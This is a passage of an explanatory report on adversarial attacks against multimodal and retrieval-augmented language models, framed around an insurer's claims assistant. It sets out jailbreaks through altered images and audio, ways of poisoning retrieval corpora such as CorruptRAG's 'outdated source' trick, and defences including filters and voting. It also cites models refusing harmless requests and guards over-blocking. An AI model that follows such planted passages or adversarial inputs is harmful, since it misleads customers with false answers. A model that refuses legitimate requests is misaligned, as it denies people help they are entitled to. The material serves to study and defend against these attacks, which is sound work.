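Here X stands for the colour values of the original photograph, δ for the amounts the attacker adds to them, u for the typed message and y for the target answer. P(y | X + δ, u) is the probability that the model gives this answer to the altered photograph and the message. Its negative logarithm is the loss, which is 4.6 if the probability is 1% and approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is its limit. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a claims handler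 would hardly notice the changes. Jain and colleagues give a general form that also covers sound, where δ alters the recording.

Attackers usually solve this with projected gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, brings any that exceed the limit back within it, and repeats. This search is easier than GCG's search for a text string because the program can adjust a colour value slightly but can only replace a token with a different one.

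In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on three open models, using the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. With full access to the weights, their attack succeeded 84.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 85.8% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98.0% on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 5% to 6% for plain text requests.

They also showed that more successful pictures can be found between two existing ones. They optimised a curve of intermediate pictures between two that worked on Qwen3-VL. All 21 pictures sampled from the curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight blend of the two. A list of known bad pictures would therefore give the insurer little protection, since an attacker can keep taking new ones from the curve. In another test, a single picture got the same model to answer 34 of 40 harmful requests that had not been used to prepare it.

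### Transfer to closed models

The insurer's customers can't calculate the loss of a closed model, so they would need a transfer attack. Many pictures prepared on one model fail on others, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found a large drop in success rate. Pictures prepared on Qwen3-VL succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, which needs no optimisation, succeeded 17.3% and 19.7% of the time.

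The method learns from the target model, so these are not pure transfer results. For each target, it trains two small classifiers on the model's responses. One predicts whether the model will answer a picture, the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful, and the optimisation favours pictures that pass both. In tests between open models, removing the first classifier cut the success rate on InternVL3.5 from 70.0% to 39.3%. An attacker who wants the higher rate must first collect many responses from the target, which gives the company running it a chance to notice.

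The averages also mix very different requests. MM-SafetyBench includes legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations, where an answer that breaks the benchmark's rules may do no serious harm. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded 59.8% of the time for financial advice and 20.6% for illegal activity, but also 49.2% for physical harm. The transfer evidence supports a real risk to closed models, though the white-box rates of 84% to 98% greatly overstate it.

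Ordinary image processing is not a dependable defence against altered photographs. When a phone or website compresses a photograph sent to the insurer, the image may lose detail, and this could disrupt a finely tuned change. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their pictures remain effective after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring.

### Speech and other sound

Much less research deals with sound. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogue, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

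*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes text jailbreaks read aloud, usually by a synthetic voice, from attacks that work through the sound itself. The first kind tests whether a model that refuses a written request also refuses the spoken one. In the second, the attacker changes the pitch, speaking rate, accent or emotion, and may leave the words the same. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) cites a large comparison in which spoken attacks succeeded more often than written ones, and other experiments in which simple edits of speed, pitch, emotion or accent significantly raised the success rate. This suggests that a model's refusals depend partly on how a request sounds, as well as on what it asks for.

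The same survey also describes the opposite error, in which models refuse harmless requests because they ignore the innocent context in the background sound. For example, a model might refuse to help a customer who calls from a noisy airport about a bomb scare that cancelled her flight.

Researchers were optimising changes to recordings before today's chatbots existed. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) describe how Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any phrase they chose. Later work hid the changes from human listeners. Both experiments were white-box. If the insurer transcribes voice messages before the model receives them, the model no longer gets accent and pitch, and a text filter can check the words. But an attacker can then target the recogniser, and the filter will check the transcript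 that the altered recording produces.

### How well defences hold

Text-only guards miss harmful words in pictures because they can't process images, so one remedy is to convert the pictures to text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a system in which the model first transcribes the picture and then restates the request in plain language. The guard screens this text, and if it finds no problem, the model answers the original input. The share of harmful pictures blocked rose from 0% to between 67% and 90%.

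The increase in false alarms depended on the guard. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more attacks and 9 points more harmless requests. WildGuard blocked 84 points more attacks, but also 69 points more harmless requests. The guards should block a smaller share of ordinary insurance claims, since the harmless requests came from a set designed to sound alarming. The two models in the study refused 26% and 60% of that set even without a guard. Restating the request instead of using the transcript unchanged lost about half of the original content words that the transcript had kept, and the guards then caught fewer attacks.

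An attacker who meets this defence can switch to another disguise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore counted a request as successful if any of eleven disguises worked, six in images and five in text. Without a defence, 89% of requests succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% on InternVL3-8B. With transcription, restatement and the strongest guard, 68% and 70% still succeeded, and the best guard alone did about as well on the Qwen model, at 66%. Most of the remaining successes used requests written as program code or words scattered across a grid of images. Screening the transcript as well as the restatement reduced the rates to between 43% and 69%, but with most guards the system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests.

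Transcription probably has little to offer against pixel changes, which the eleven disguises did not include. An altered photograph of a suitcase contains no words to transcribe. A detector that reads the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to an answer, doesn't need any. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) takes the activations from a middle layer just before the answer begins, and a small network compresses them to 256 numbers, z. One version then compares z with stored examples:

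score = |z − h| − |z − m|

The vertical bars denote distance, h is the fiftieth-nearest harmless example, and m is the fiftieth-nearest malicious one. Using the fiftieth-nearest example instead of the nearest prevents a few odd examples from determining the result. A high score means the input lies closer to the known attacks, so the software blocks it.

The stored attacks matter because an earlier detector, which learned only from harmless inputs, tended to treat anything unfamiliar as an attack. When its test included new kinds of harmless material, such as medical images, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%. The versions that use both harmless and attack examples caught 94% to 98% of attacks on two open models, including a type that was not in their training data, but wrongly flagged 10% to 25% of harmless inputs. If the insurer's honest customers send 20,000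 photographs a month, even a 10% rate would produce 2,000 false alarms a month.

Both versions failed to detect escalation over several messages until they had examples of it, but 5 to 10 examples improved detection dramatically. The main experiments used existing attacks, so they don't show how well the detector would work against an adaptive one. An attacker who had the weights of both the model and the detector could add the detector's score to the loss and optimise an image against both. The insurer could use such a detector only if it hosted the model itself or the provider offered one, since customers of a closed model don't see its activations.

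Developers can also include pictures in the safety training. VLGuard, the last model in the HACA table, is a LLaVA model trained this way. FigStep succeeded against it 7.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for LLaVA-1.6, although the two models also differ in other ways. HACA still succeeded against VLGuard 83.1% of the time. Undisguised requests succeeded 30.0% of the time, more often than the same requests in FigStep's form. This suggests that the training taught the model to recognise certain kinds of picture better than harmful requests in general.

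A defence that checks the answer doesn't need to interpret the picture. FragGuard, proposed by Das and colleagues, cuts the answer into short fragments, has three language models score each fragment for harm, and blocks the whole answer if the highest score passes a threshold. This can catch one harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless answer, but each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm. An answer of ten fragments gets 30 scores, and if each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, the system would block 26% of harmless answers of that length. Harm scores would also be of little use when a doctored photograph leads the claims assistant to approve an undeserved refund, because the command to issue it looks the same as the command to issue a deserved one.

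## Poisoned text in a retrieval corpus

Like the false passage about ski equipment, a planted note can mislead the claims assistant without any jailbreak. For example, the note might say that baggage claims have no excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays).

### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what such a passage has to do. It must rank among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question (the retrieval condition), and once in the context it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The chance of success is therefore roughly

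P(success) = P(retrieved) · P(adopted | retrieved)

where the second factor is the chance that the model adopts the false answer from a passage it has received.

Suppose the customer asks what excess she pays on a damaged suitcase, and the retriever returns the three best passages. With invented similarity scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Passage | Similarity to her question | Rank before | Rank after |
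|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note that repeats the question and says no excess applies | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Help page on reporting damaged luggage | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Airline notice about damage found at baggage claim | 0.78 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy clause that sets the excess at $100 | 0.74 | 3 | 4 |
| List of items the policy covers | 0.69 | 4 | 5 |

The policy clause shares few words with her question, so it only just made the top three. The planted note repeats the question and ranks first, which pushes the clause out. The only statement about the excess that the model now receives is false. If the retriever returned four passages, the model would receive both statements and have to choose between them.

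### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can add texts but cannot read the corpus or query the model. The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, with a false answer Rᵢ for each, and looks for the set of planted texts Γ that produces as many of these answers as possible:

maximise over Γ: (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, topk(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the genuine corpus, D ∪ Γ is the same corpus with the planted texts added, and topk gives the passages the retriever returns. The bracket is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

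Solving this directly would take the model's weights and a great deal of computation. PoisonedRAG instead builds each planted text from two parts:

P = S ‖ I

The second part, I, is a short false statement that meets the generation condition. The attacker has another language model write it, checks whether that model gives the false answer when it sees only this statement, and tries again if it doesn't. Two or three attempts were usually enough. The first part, S, meets the retrieval condition. In the black-box version the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and simply sets S = Q, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's weights and searches for a better opening:

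S = the S′ that maximises sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ‖ I) )

Here f_Q and f_T are the parts of the retriever that turn questions and passages into embeddings. The search starts from the question and swaps words when doing so raises the similarity.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 100 factual questions from each of three public collections. They planted five texts per question and retrieved the five top-ranked texts. On Natural Questions, whose corpus holds 2,681,468 genuine Wikipedia texts, the black-box version succeeded 97% of the time with Google's PaLM 2. It reached 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web pages. Corpus size gave little protection, since a planted text competes only with the few genuine passages close to the question.

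Knowing the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker. On Natural Questions, the white-box attack raised the share of planted texts among the top five retrieved from 96% to 100%, but the success rate stayed at 97%.

Neither part of the text was enough by itself on that collection. Texts that contained only the question filled the top five search results but misled the model 3% of the time. Texts that contained only the false statement took just under half of those places and misled it 69% of the time. On HotpotQA the false statement worked by itself, probably because a statement that answers a long question already repeats most of the question.

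Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the responses themselves, they got similar success rates, such as 92% instead of 97% with GPT-4.

### One passage against several true ones

A simpler weakness of the 97% figure is that the model saw almost no genuine text. There were five planted texts and room for five passages in each context, and planted texts filled 96% of those places on average. The experiment therefore shows mainly that a model repeats what nearly all its documents agree on.

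Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that planting five texts per question is unrealistic. For 50 questions from Natural Questions, they found that the top five retrieved passages usually included fewer than three relevant ones even without an attack, so five planted texts easily outnumber them. Planting that many for every question also takes more effort and is easier to notice. When they allowed only one planted text per question, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on four GPT models.

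The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, also plants one text and succeeded 85% to 97% of the time. The retriever almost always found both kinds of text. With GPT-4o-mini, for instance, it returned PoisonedRAG's text for 99% of questions and CorruptRAG's for 98%, but the attacks succeeded 69% and 97% of the time. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate gives the second factor in the formula above, about 70% for PoisonedRAG and 99% for CorruptRAG. Nearly all of the improvement came from getting the model to give the attacker's answer once the text was retrieved.

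CorruptRAG does this by discrediting the other passages. The planted text states the true answer, calls it outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. In the insurer's case, a note might say that the $100 excess ended with this year's revision and that older documents still mention it. The genuine clause then looks like one of those older documents, so the contradiction seems to confirm the note. Adding more genuine passages may only add more text that looks outdated. The model cannot look up which revision is in force, so it has only the wording to go by. Insurers do revise their policies, and a real notice of a change would read much the same.

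The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 88% when the false answer came before the warning about outdated sources instead of after it. The attacker also has to know the true answer, but anyone can get that by asking the assistant.

CorruptRAG comes in two versions. The first joins the question, the warning and the false answer in a fixed pattern, and it can fail when a customer asks a different question about the same fact. In the second, a language model rewrites that text as an ordinary informational passage, so that it can also affect the answers to related questions. For example, a passage of this kind about the excess could change the answer to "How much of my $400 suitcase will you refund?"

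A lone false document tends to fail to change a model's answer, because models favour answers that several documents share and answers that agree with their training. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), addresses this by planting a text that covers every element of the question and the links between them, so that it looks more complete than genuine passages that each answer only a part. The text also cites a suitable institution and a recent date. With one planted text per question, the attack's average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

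A separate experiment shows how much the appeal to authority contributes. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, and varied how much of the retrieved material was correct. When three quarters of the documents were correct, plain false documents misled GPT-4o in 2.5% of cases. Adding an institution's endorsement and a recent date to the false documents raised the rate to 46.1%, even though GPT-4o could answer the questions without the documents.

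The same techniques help true documents. When three quarters of the documents were false, rewriting the true ones to cover the whole question raised the share of questions GPT models answered correctly from 72.8% to 83.2%. The insurer, for example, could write "the excess on damaged luggage is $100" next to its legal clause. That helps against competing passages in general, though an attacker can still claim that the clearer sentence is outdated.

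In a test with GPT-3.5, three earlier rounds of related discussion reduced AuthChain's success rate from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the earlier discussion may contain evidence for the right answer. Rewording the question made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need to guess the customer's exact words.

The most recent of these attacks, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), presents the claimed update as a story. A language model writes a passage that first accepts the old answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. The default is 15 authorities, although tests with 5 to 25 gave similar results. In the paper's comparison, ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.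 On Natural Questions, AuthChain succeeded 80% to 83% of the time, and PoisonedRAG with one text per question succeeded 30% to 46% of the time.

These figures are much stronger evidence about persuasion than about retrieval. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages from the 2.7 million in the full corpus and added 100 planted ones. Almost half of the indexed passages were therefore poisoned, and the retriever returned at least one of them for every question. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, a planted text reached the top five for only 66% of questions. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and each figure comes from a single run. Within those limits, the persuasive effect looks real, because ToxicRAG's passages ranked first less often than PoisonedRAG's but misled the models more often.

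### What happens when the truth is better represented

PoisonedRAG's measured success rate varies widely between studies. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one text per question in a corpus of 361,000 passages and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim. PoisonedRAG succeeded 48.2% of the time in this test. Qian's own attack, which uses the retriever's weights to edit a genuine passage while keeping it fluent and adds a matching false claim, succeeded 57.5% of the time. This is well below the rates that CorruptRAG and AuthChain report from their own tests, but Qian used a different model and a stricter judge.

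A common test for many attacks is therefore more informative than the original papers' figures. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five public collections of questions. They also made a medium and a large expansion of each collection by adding more texts that contain the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and the same model judged the answers. These are the success rates for some of the attacks on Natural Questions:

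| Attack | Goal | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | False answer | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed pattern | False answer | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | False answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Optimised blocker text | No answer | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | No answer when a trigger appears | 99% | 5% | 3% |

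On the original corpus, the retriever returned only one correct text for most questions, so the planted texts had little competition. In the expansions, more correct texts scored higher than the planted ones and pushed them out of the top five. This explains most of the collapse of CorruptRAG's fixed pattern, whose retrieval score fell from 0.86 to 0.07 on the medium expansion. The score combines how many planted texts reach the top five with how much of the top five they fill.

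Agreement among the correct texts also helped lower the success rate. For black-box PoisonedRAG, the retrieval score halved from 0.96 to 0.48, but the success rate fell by more than four fifths. Many planted texts still reached the model but did not change its answer, because it now had several sources for the right one. The rewritten CorruptRAG texts were the least affected, and still succeeded between 12% and 44% of the time on the large expansions of the five collections.

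The benchmark doesn't show how well a single planted text works. With one planted text in the top five, the retrieval score can't exceed 0.33, so a score of 0.86 implies that the benchmark used several CorruptRAG texts per question. Five of the benchmark's eight authors also helped to create CorruptRAG, but they report much lower success rates for it on the expanded corpora, so the results don't seem to favour their own attack. In their earlier paper, a defence that adds correct knowledge reduced CorruptRAG's success rate only from 97% to 80%, but cut PoisonedRAG's from 69% to 14%.

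For the insurer, the expansions suggest that common questions are safer than rare ones. The excess on luggage probably appears in the policy, on several help pages and in old replies to customers, while the excess on a hired wheelchair may appear in only one clause. A planted note about the wheelchair excess would then compete with that clause alone. Repeating every fact in many places would help, but only if the insurer updates all the copies when a fact changes. A forgotten copy with last year's excess would make a planted warning about outdated documents more believable.

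All ten models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested were vulnerable, but Claude resisted false answers markedly better than the others. The newest large models in these experiments date from spring 2025, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The attacks were weaker in conversation here too, partly because the test system used earlier messages to rewrite each question before searching, and the planted texts matched the rewritten question less well. None of the seven defences, which range from filters to changes in how the model weighs its documents, stopped every attack, and most worked better against attacks meant to block answers than against those meant to produce false ones.

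### Blocking answers, shifting opinions and trigger words

An attacker may want the assistant to give no answer at all. For example, an airline that supplies notices to the insurer's corpus might not want customers to learn how to claim compensation from the airline. It could plant a text that leads the assistant to reply that it doesn't have enough information. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call such a text a blocker document. They point out that this attack is harder to notice than a false answer. Models often decline to answer, and a refusal gives the customer no figure to check against her policy.

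A blocker has the same two-part structure as a PoisonedRAG text, with the question in front to get it retrieved. For the second part, Shafran and colleagues tried a command to ignore the other documents, a passage written by a language model, and a search method of their own. The search starts with 50 exclamation marks and repeatedly replaces one token at a time, keeping whichever replacement brings the system's reply closest to a chosen refusal. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model or the retriever, but must be able to edit the document and ask the question repeatedly. The search tries 32 replacements per step for up to 1,000 steps, so it could require 32,000 questions. A company that monitors its traffic should notice that many, but an attacker could instead prepare the text on a similar system of his own.

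Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block. A blocker can work by making the question seem unsafe to answer, which is more effective against a model that refuses readily. In the benchmark, the three kinds of blocker succeeded between 59% and 87% of the time on Natural Questions, but no more than 5% of the time on expanded versions of that dataset. When a model has several passages that answer the question, it seems hard to make it respond as if it had none.

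An attacker can target questions that have no single right answer. If a customer asks whether an airline treats passengers fairly, for example, planted passages could move the assistant's summary from mixed to favourable. Xu and colleagues list FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG as attacks that aim to shift an answer's stance on a topic. Success is harder to define here than for a factual question, because a tester must decide how large a change in tone counts and measure how much the answers varied before the attack. Each planted passage may also be a fair statement of one side, so checking it for errors would find nothing.

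Opinion attacks usually have to work on questions that the attacker can't list in advance. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on known questions from attacks on a whole family of future questions or on unknown records. They put 31 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed in the second group, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers deal with such targets. Some attackers plan for a sample of likely questions, while others group many questions and write a few texts for each group.

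A trigger attack selects its questions by a word. The planted text should come up for any question that contains, for instance, a particular airline's name, and stay out of sight otherwise. For questions q that contain the trigger word t, the attacker who wants refusals tries to

maximise over Γ: the average of 1[ LLM(q, topk(q, D ∪ Γ)) = refusal ]

The questions share little except the trigger word, so copying one question into the poisoned text doesn't bring its embedding close to the others. The attacker needs the retriever's weights to find a text whose embedding is close to all of them. The poisoned text resembles a backdoor, but it is in the corpus instead of the model's weights.

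The evidence for trigger attacks is mixed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues measured a 99% success rate for AgentPoison on Natural Questions, but only 35% for BadRAG and 0% for Phantom, although the benchmark reproduced both as their inventors described them. These two attacks failed mostly at retrieval. Phantom's texts never reached the top five, and BadRAG's retrieval score was 0.37. An attacker who can't test against the real corpus can't tell in advance which outcome to expect.

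### Who can write to a corpus

All these attacks assume that the planted text gets into the corpus, which for some sources takes no special access. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, put up a website, post a review or write on a forum, and an application that indexes such pages takes in whatever they contain at the time. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's pages. People have also long manipulated web pages to rank higher in search engines, so some already have the skill and commercial motive to meet the retrieval condition.

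More people can add text to a private corpus than its owner may realise. Shafran and colleagues mention customer feedback and network logs, both of which contain text that outsiders can influence, and Zou and colleagues mention insiders. If the insurer indexes past support tickets to help the assistant with similar cases, any customer who opens a ticket can add text to the corpus. On a shared drive, so can every employee and contractor with permission to save files. One of them might save an old draft of the policy by mistake, and the retriever would process it the same way as a document planted by an attacker.

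Review before indexing can stop some planted texts, but fluent ones are hard to recognise. In a small study by Qian that used 150 passages, people rated 78% of SilentRetrieval's texts as likely to pass review, compared with 12% for an older attack that produces gibberish. Qian calls this preliminary, and the raters weren't guarding a real corpus. An employee who knows the insurer's policies should catch a false excess more easily than a stranger would, but a false claim about a foreign airline's rules might get past both.

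The experiments provide little evidence about attacks outside the laboratory. Researchers planted the texts in copies of public test collections, and Lu and colleagues state explicitly that they put none into a live service. *One Shot Dominance* names private corpora with strict access controls, and specialised ones that verify their content, as untested. The published success rates therefore describe what happens after a text has been admitted:

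P(real success) = P(admitted) · P(retrieved | admitted) · P(adopted | retrieved)

If the insurer's checks let through one planted note in fifty, an attack with a 90% success rate in the laboratory would work 1.8% of the time. A public wiki or an unmoderated ticket system may let through nearly all planted text. These papers don't measure how much gets through in any working application, or how often anyone tries.

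## Defences against poisoned passages

The insurer can still stop a planted note from affecting answers after it has entered the corpus. Software can filter the passages the retriever returns, monitor how strongly each one influences the answer, or have the model answer from each passage separately and tally the answers. If these defences fail, the insurer can trace a false answer back to the text that caused it.

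### Filters on retrieved passages

The simplest filters measure fluency. A small language model goes through a passage of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and calculates how surprising they are on average:

surprise = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity filter removes any passage that is less predictable to a language model than almost all genuine ones. This works against gibberish but not against fluent false statements. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried such a filter on the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, and it missed every one.

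Other filters use similarity. RAGuard checks whether a passage is unusually close to the question and whether its two halves differ in fluency. TrustRAG first clusters the embeddings of the retrieved passages and removes those that are too similar to each other. An attacker who plants five texts for one question usually produces five near-copies, so this clustering step can work well against PoisonedRAG.

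A clustering filter can miss a single planted note because the note has no near-copies. It may also flag honest documents, which often repeat each other, as when the insurer states the luggage excess in its policy and on several help pages. In Kumar and Sahaym's test on a collection of financial documents, TrustRAG's first stage missed less than 1% of the planted passages but also removed 66.5% of the genuine ones.

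### Why a good detector can have a useless threshold

A filter has to rank passages by suspicion and then decide where to cut. Researchers often measure the ranking by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one:

AUROC = P(score of poisoned passage > score of genuine passage)

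An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a random one. Suppose that in testing, planted notes score about 0.99 and genuine passages about 0.01, so the insurer blocks every passage that scores above 0.5. Later, an attacker writes notes in a different style, and they score 0.2. The AUROC is still 1 because these notes rank above every genuine passage, but the filter lets all of them through.

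Kumar and Sahaym argue that published tests make this failure likely because the poison in them is too easy to recognise. They surveyed 21 evaluations of defences. In 8, the planted passages verifiably contained the target question word for word, as they do when PoisonedRAG's released code generates them. Another 5 had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. In one of these, word count alone separated poisoned from genuine passages almost perfectly. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many genuine passages the defence removed at the threshold it would use in practice.

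They then removed the giveaways and ran the filters again. In one test they deleted the opening question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else, and the retriever still found 93% of them. In another they used meaningless shuffled words to pad short planted passages to the normal length of passages in a medical collection. The learned scorer in the table is a small neural network that they trained themselves.

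| Change to the planted passages | Filter | AUROC before and after | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question deleted | RAGuard | 0.953, 0.758 | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| Opening question deleted | TrustRAG, first stage | Gives no score | 0% | 7.0% |
| Padded to normal length | TrustRAG, first stage | Gives no score | 0% | 82.7% |
| Padded to normal length | Learned scorer | 1.000, 0.953 | 0% | 98.6% |

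The learned scorer still ranked the padded passages well but missed nearly all of them, because it had learned to associate poison with short passages. A threshold that accepted 5% false alarms would have reduced the misses to 32.1%, so recalibration could recover part of the loss. When the planted passages had neither the question nor an unusual length, the scorer's AUROC on the medical collection fell to 0.503, which is so close to chance that no threshold would help. However, the retriever found only 18% of the planted passages in that case.

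An attacker can avoid that loss of retrieval by copying a genuine passage and changing only the fact that matters. When such passages were also matched for length, 86.2% still reached the candidate set on Natural Questions, and the scorer missed 94.8% of them. In the insurer's case, the attacker would copy the insurer's own clause and change $100 to $0.

TrustRAG's good result in the first test also needs qualifying. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the five top-ranked passages for each of 100 questions. With the question left in place, nearly all of those passages were poisoned, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84 questions, which removed the false answer but left the model no passages from which to give the true one.

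The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection and at most about 34,000 documents, and most of the defences are Kumar and Sahaym's own versions. Their scorer also failed partly because of the particular network they used. A model made of decision trees, trained on the same features, missed none of the padded passages, so the results don't show that every filter will fail. They do show that a high detection rate is weak evidence unless its publisher also reports the false alarms and how the poison was made.

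### Which passage the model relied on

A filter can also run after the model has drafted an answer and check which passages the answer came from. A model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Through the Stealth Lens* that one false passage among nine true ones can determine the answer only if it has unusual influence, which should be visible in the weights.

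Their method adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to each passage, A(t), and converts it to a percentage of the total:

share(t) = 100 · A(t) / Σⱼ A(j)

One version counts only the five or ten most attended tokens in each passage, so that a passage doesn't score higher just because it is long. If the variance of the attention shares exceeds a threshold, the software removes the passage with the largest share and recalculates the shares. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed the assumed maximum number of passages an attacker could plant.

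The variance threshold was 26.2 in the experiments. Ten passages with equal shares of 10% have a variance of 0. If one passage has 37% and the others have 7% each, the variance is 81 and the filter removes the passage with 37%. When the other nine shares are equal, the variance reaches the threshold once one passage has roughly 25%.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter with one poisoned passage among ten. On questions about recent news, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 26.6% to 9.2%, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 69.8% to 63.0%. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention weights, so the researchers used those of a small open model given the same passages. The insurer could do the same if it used a closed model. Results varied with the setting. On a small DeepSeek model, PoisonedRAG succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it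 when the filter counted only the top five tokens.

Kumar and Sahaym's survey adds that the poison in this evaluation repeated its false statement twice, which may have made it easier to detect, and that the false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 45%. Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter. They searched for passages that make the false answer likely while keeping attention evenly spread:

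minimise: −log P(false answer) + 0.1 · (variance of shares)

These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time in tests on 20 questions per collection. The attacker needed full access to the model and the exact text of the other passages, neither of which an outsider normally has. The attack took up to about three hours of computation per question.

Rare facts are a more ordinary problem for this filter, which assumes that at least two genuine passages support the right answer. If only one clause gives the excess on a hired wheelchair, the model must concentrate on that clause to answer correctly. The filter may then remove the clause as an anomaly, and the insurer would lose a correct answer even though there was no attack.

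Some detectors, such as RevPRAG, examine activations instead of attention. RevPRAG's evaluation reports false alarms, but its code had not been released, so Kumar and Sahaym could not determine whether the poisoned passages in its tests contained the question.

### Answering separately and voting

All these filters depend on detecting poisoned passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which instead limits how much any one passage can affect the final answer. The model generates a separate answer from each passage alone, or a statement that the passage contains none. The software then combines the answers.

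The simplest way to combine them is a vote, and its protection can be calculated. Suppose that the genuine passages give c votes to the correct answer and w to the most popular wrong one. An attacker gets p poisoned passages into the results. In the worst case each of them displaces a passage that voted correctly and adds a vote for that wrong answer. The correct answer then has c − p votes and the wrong one has w + p, so the correct answer wins if

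c − p > w + p

which is the same as

c − w > 2p

The lead must therefore exceed twice the number of poisoned passages. Say the insurer retrieves ten passages about the luggage excess, of which seven support $100, one supports $50 and two contain no answer. The lead is 6, which protects against two poisoned passages but not three:

| Poisoned passages | Votes for $100 | Votes for $50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
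| 0 | 7 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Correct |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

This worst case applies to an attacker who can edit existing passages and so choose which votes to remove. An attacker who can only add passages pushes out the lowest-ranked ones, so Xiang and colleagues give a tighter condition for this case. The defender ignores the p lowest-ranked genuine passages and checks that the correct answer leads by more than p votes among the rest. If the two passages without an answer rank last, three planted passages can push out those two and at most one correct vote, so $100 still wins by 6 to 4.

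The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, even if the attacker knows the whole system. CorruptRAG is so effective because it claims that older documents are outdated, but here that claim can't influence the other votes because the model never reads it alongside the genuine clause. The guarantee does assume that the attacker controls no more than p of the retrieved passages, that the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same passage, and that the software can identify which answers agree. It also assumes that most of the genuine passages are right. If seven old help pages give last year's excess and one notice gives the new figure, the old figure will win the vote.

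When few passages are relevant, the correct answer has little or no lead in the vote. The question about the wheelchair excess might get one correct vote and nine abstentions. A single planted note can then produce a tie, or win outright if it pushes the correct clause out of the results. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person who had only those passages couldn't tell which answer was right either.

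Voting on open-ended answers requires counting "$100" and "one hundred dollars" as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without reading the passages again. Another version adds up the model's next-token probabilities across all passages. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so a single poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

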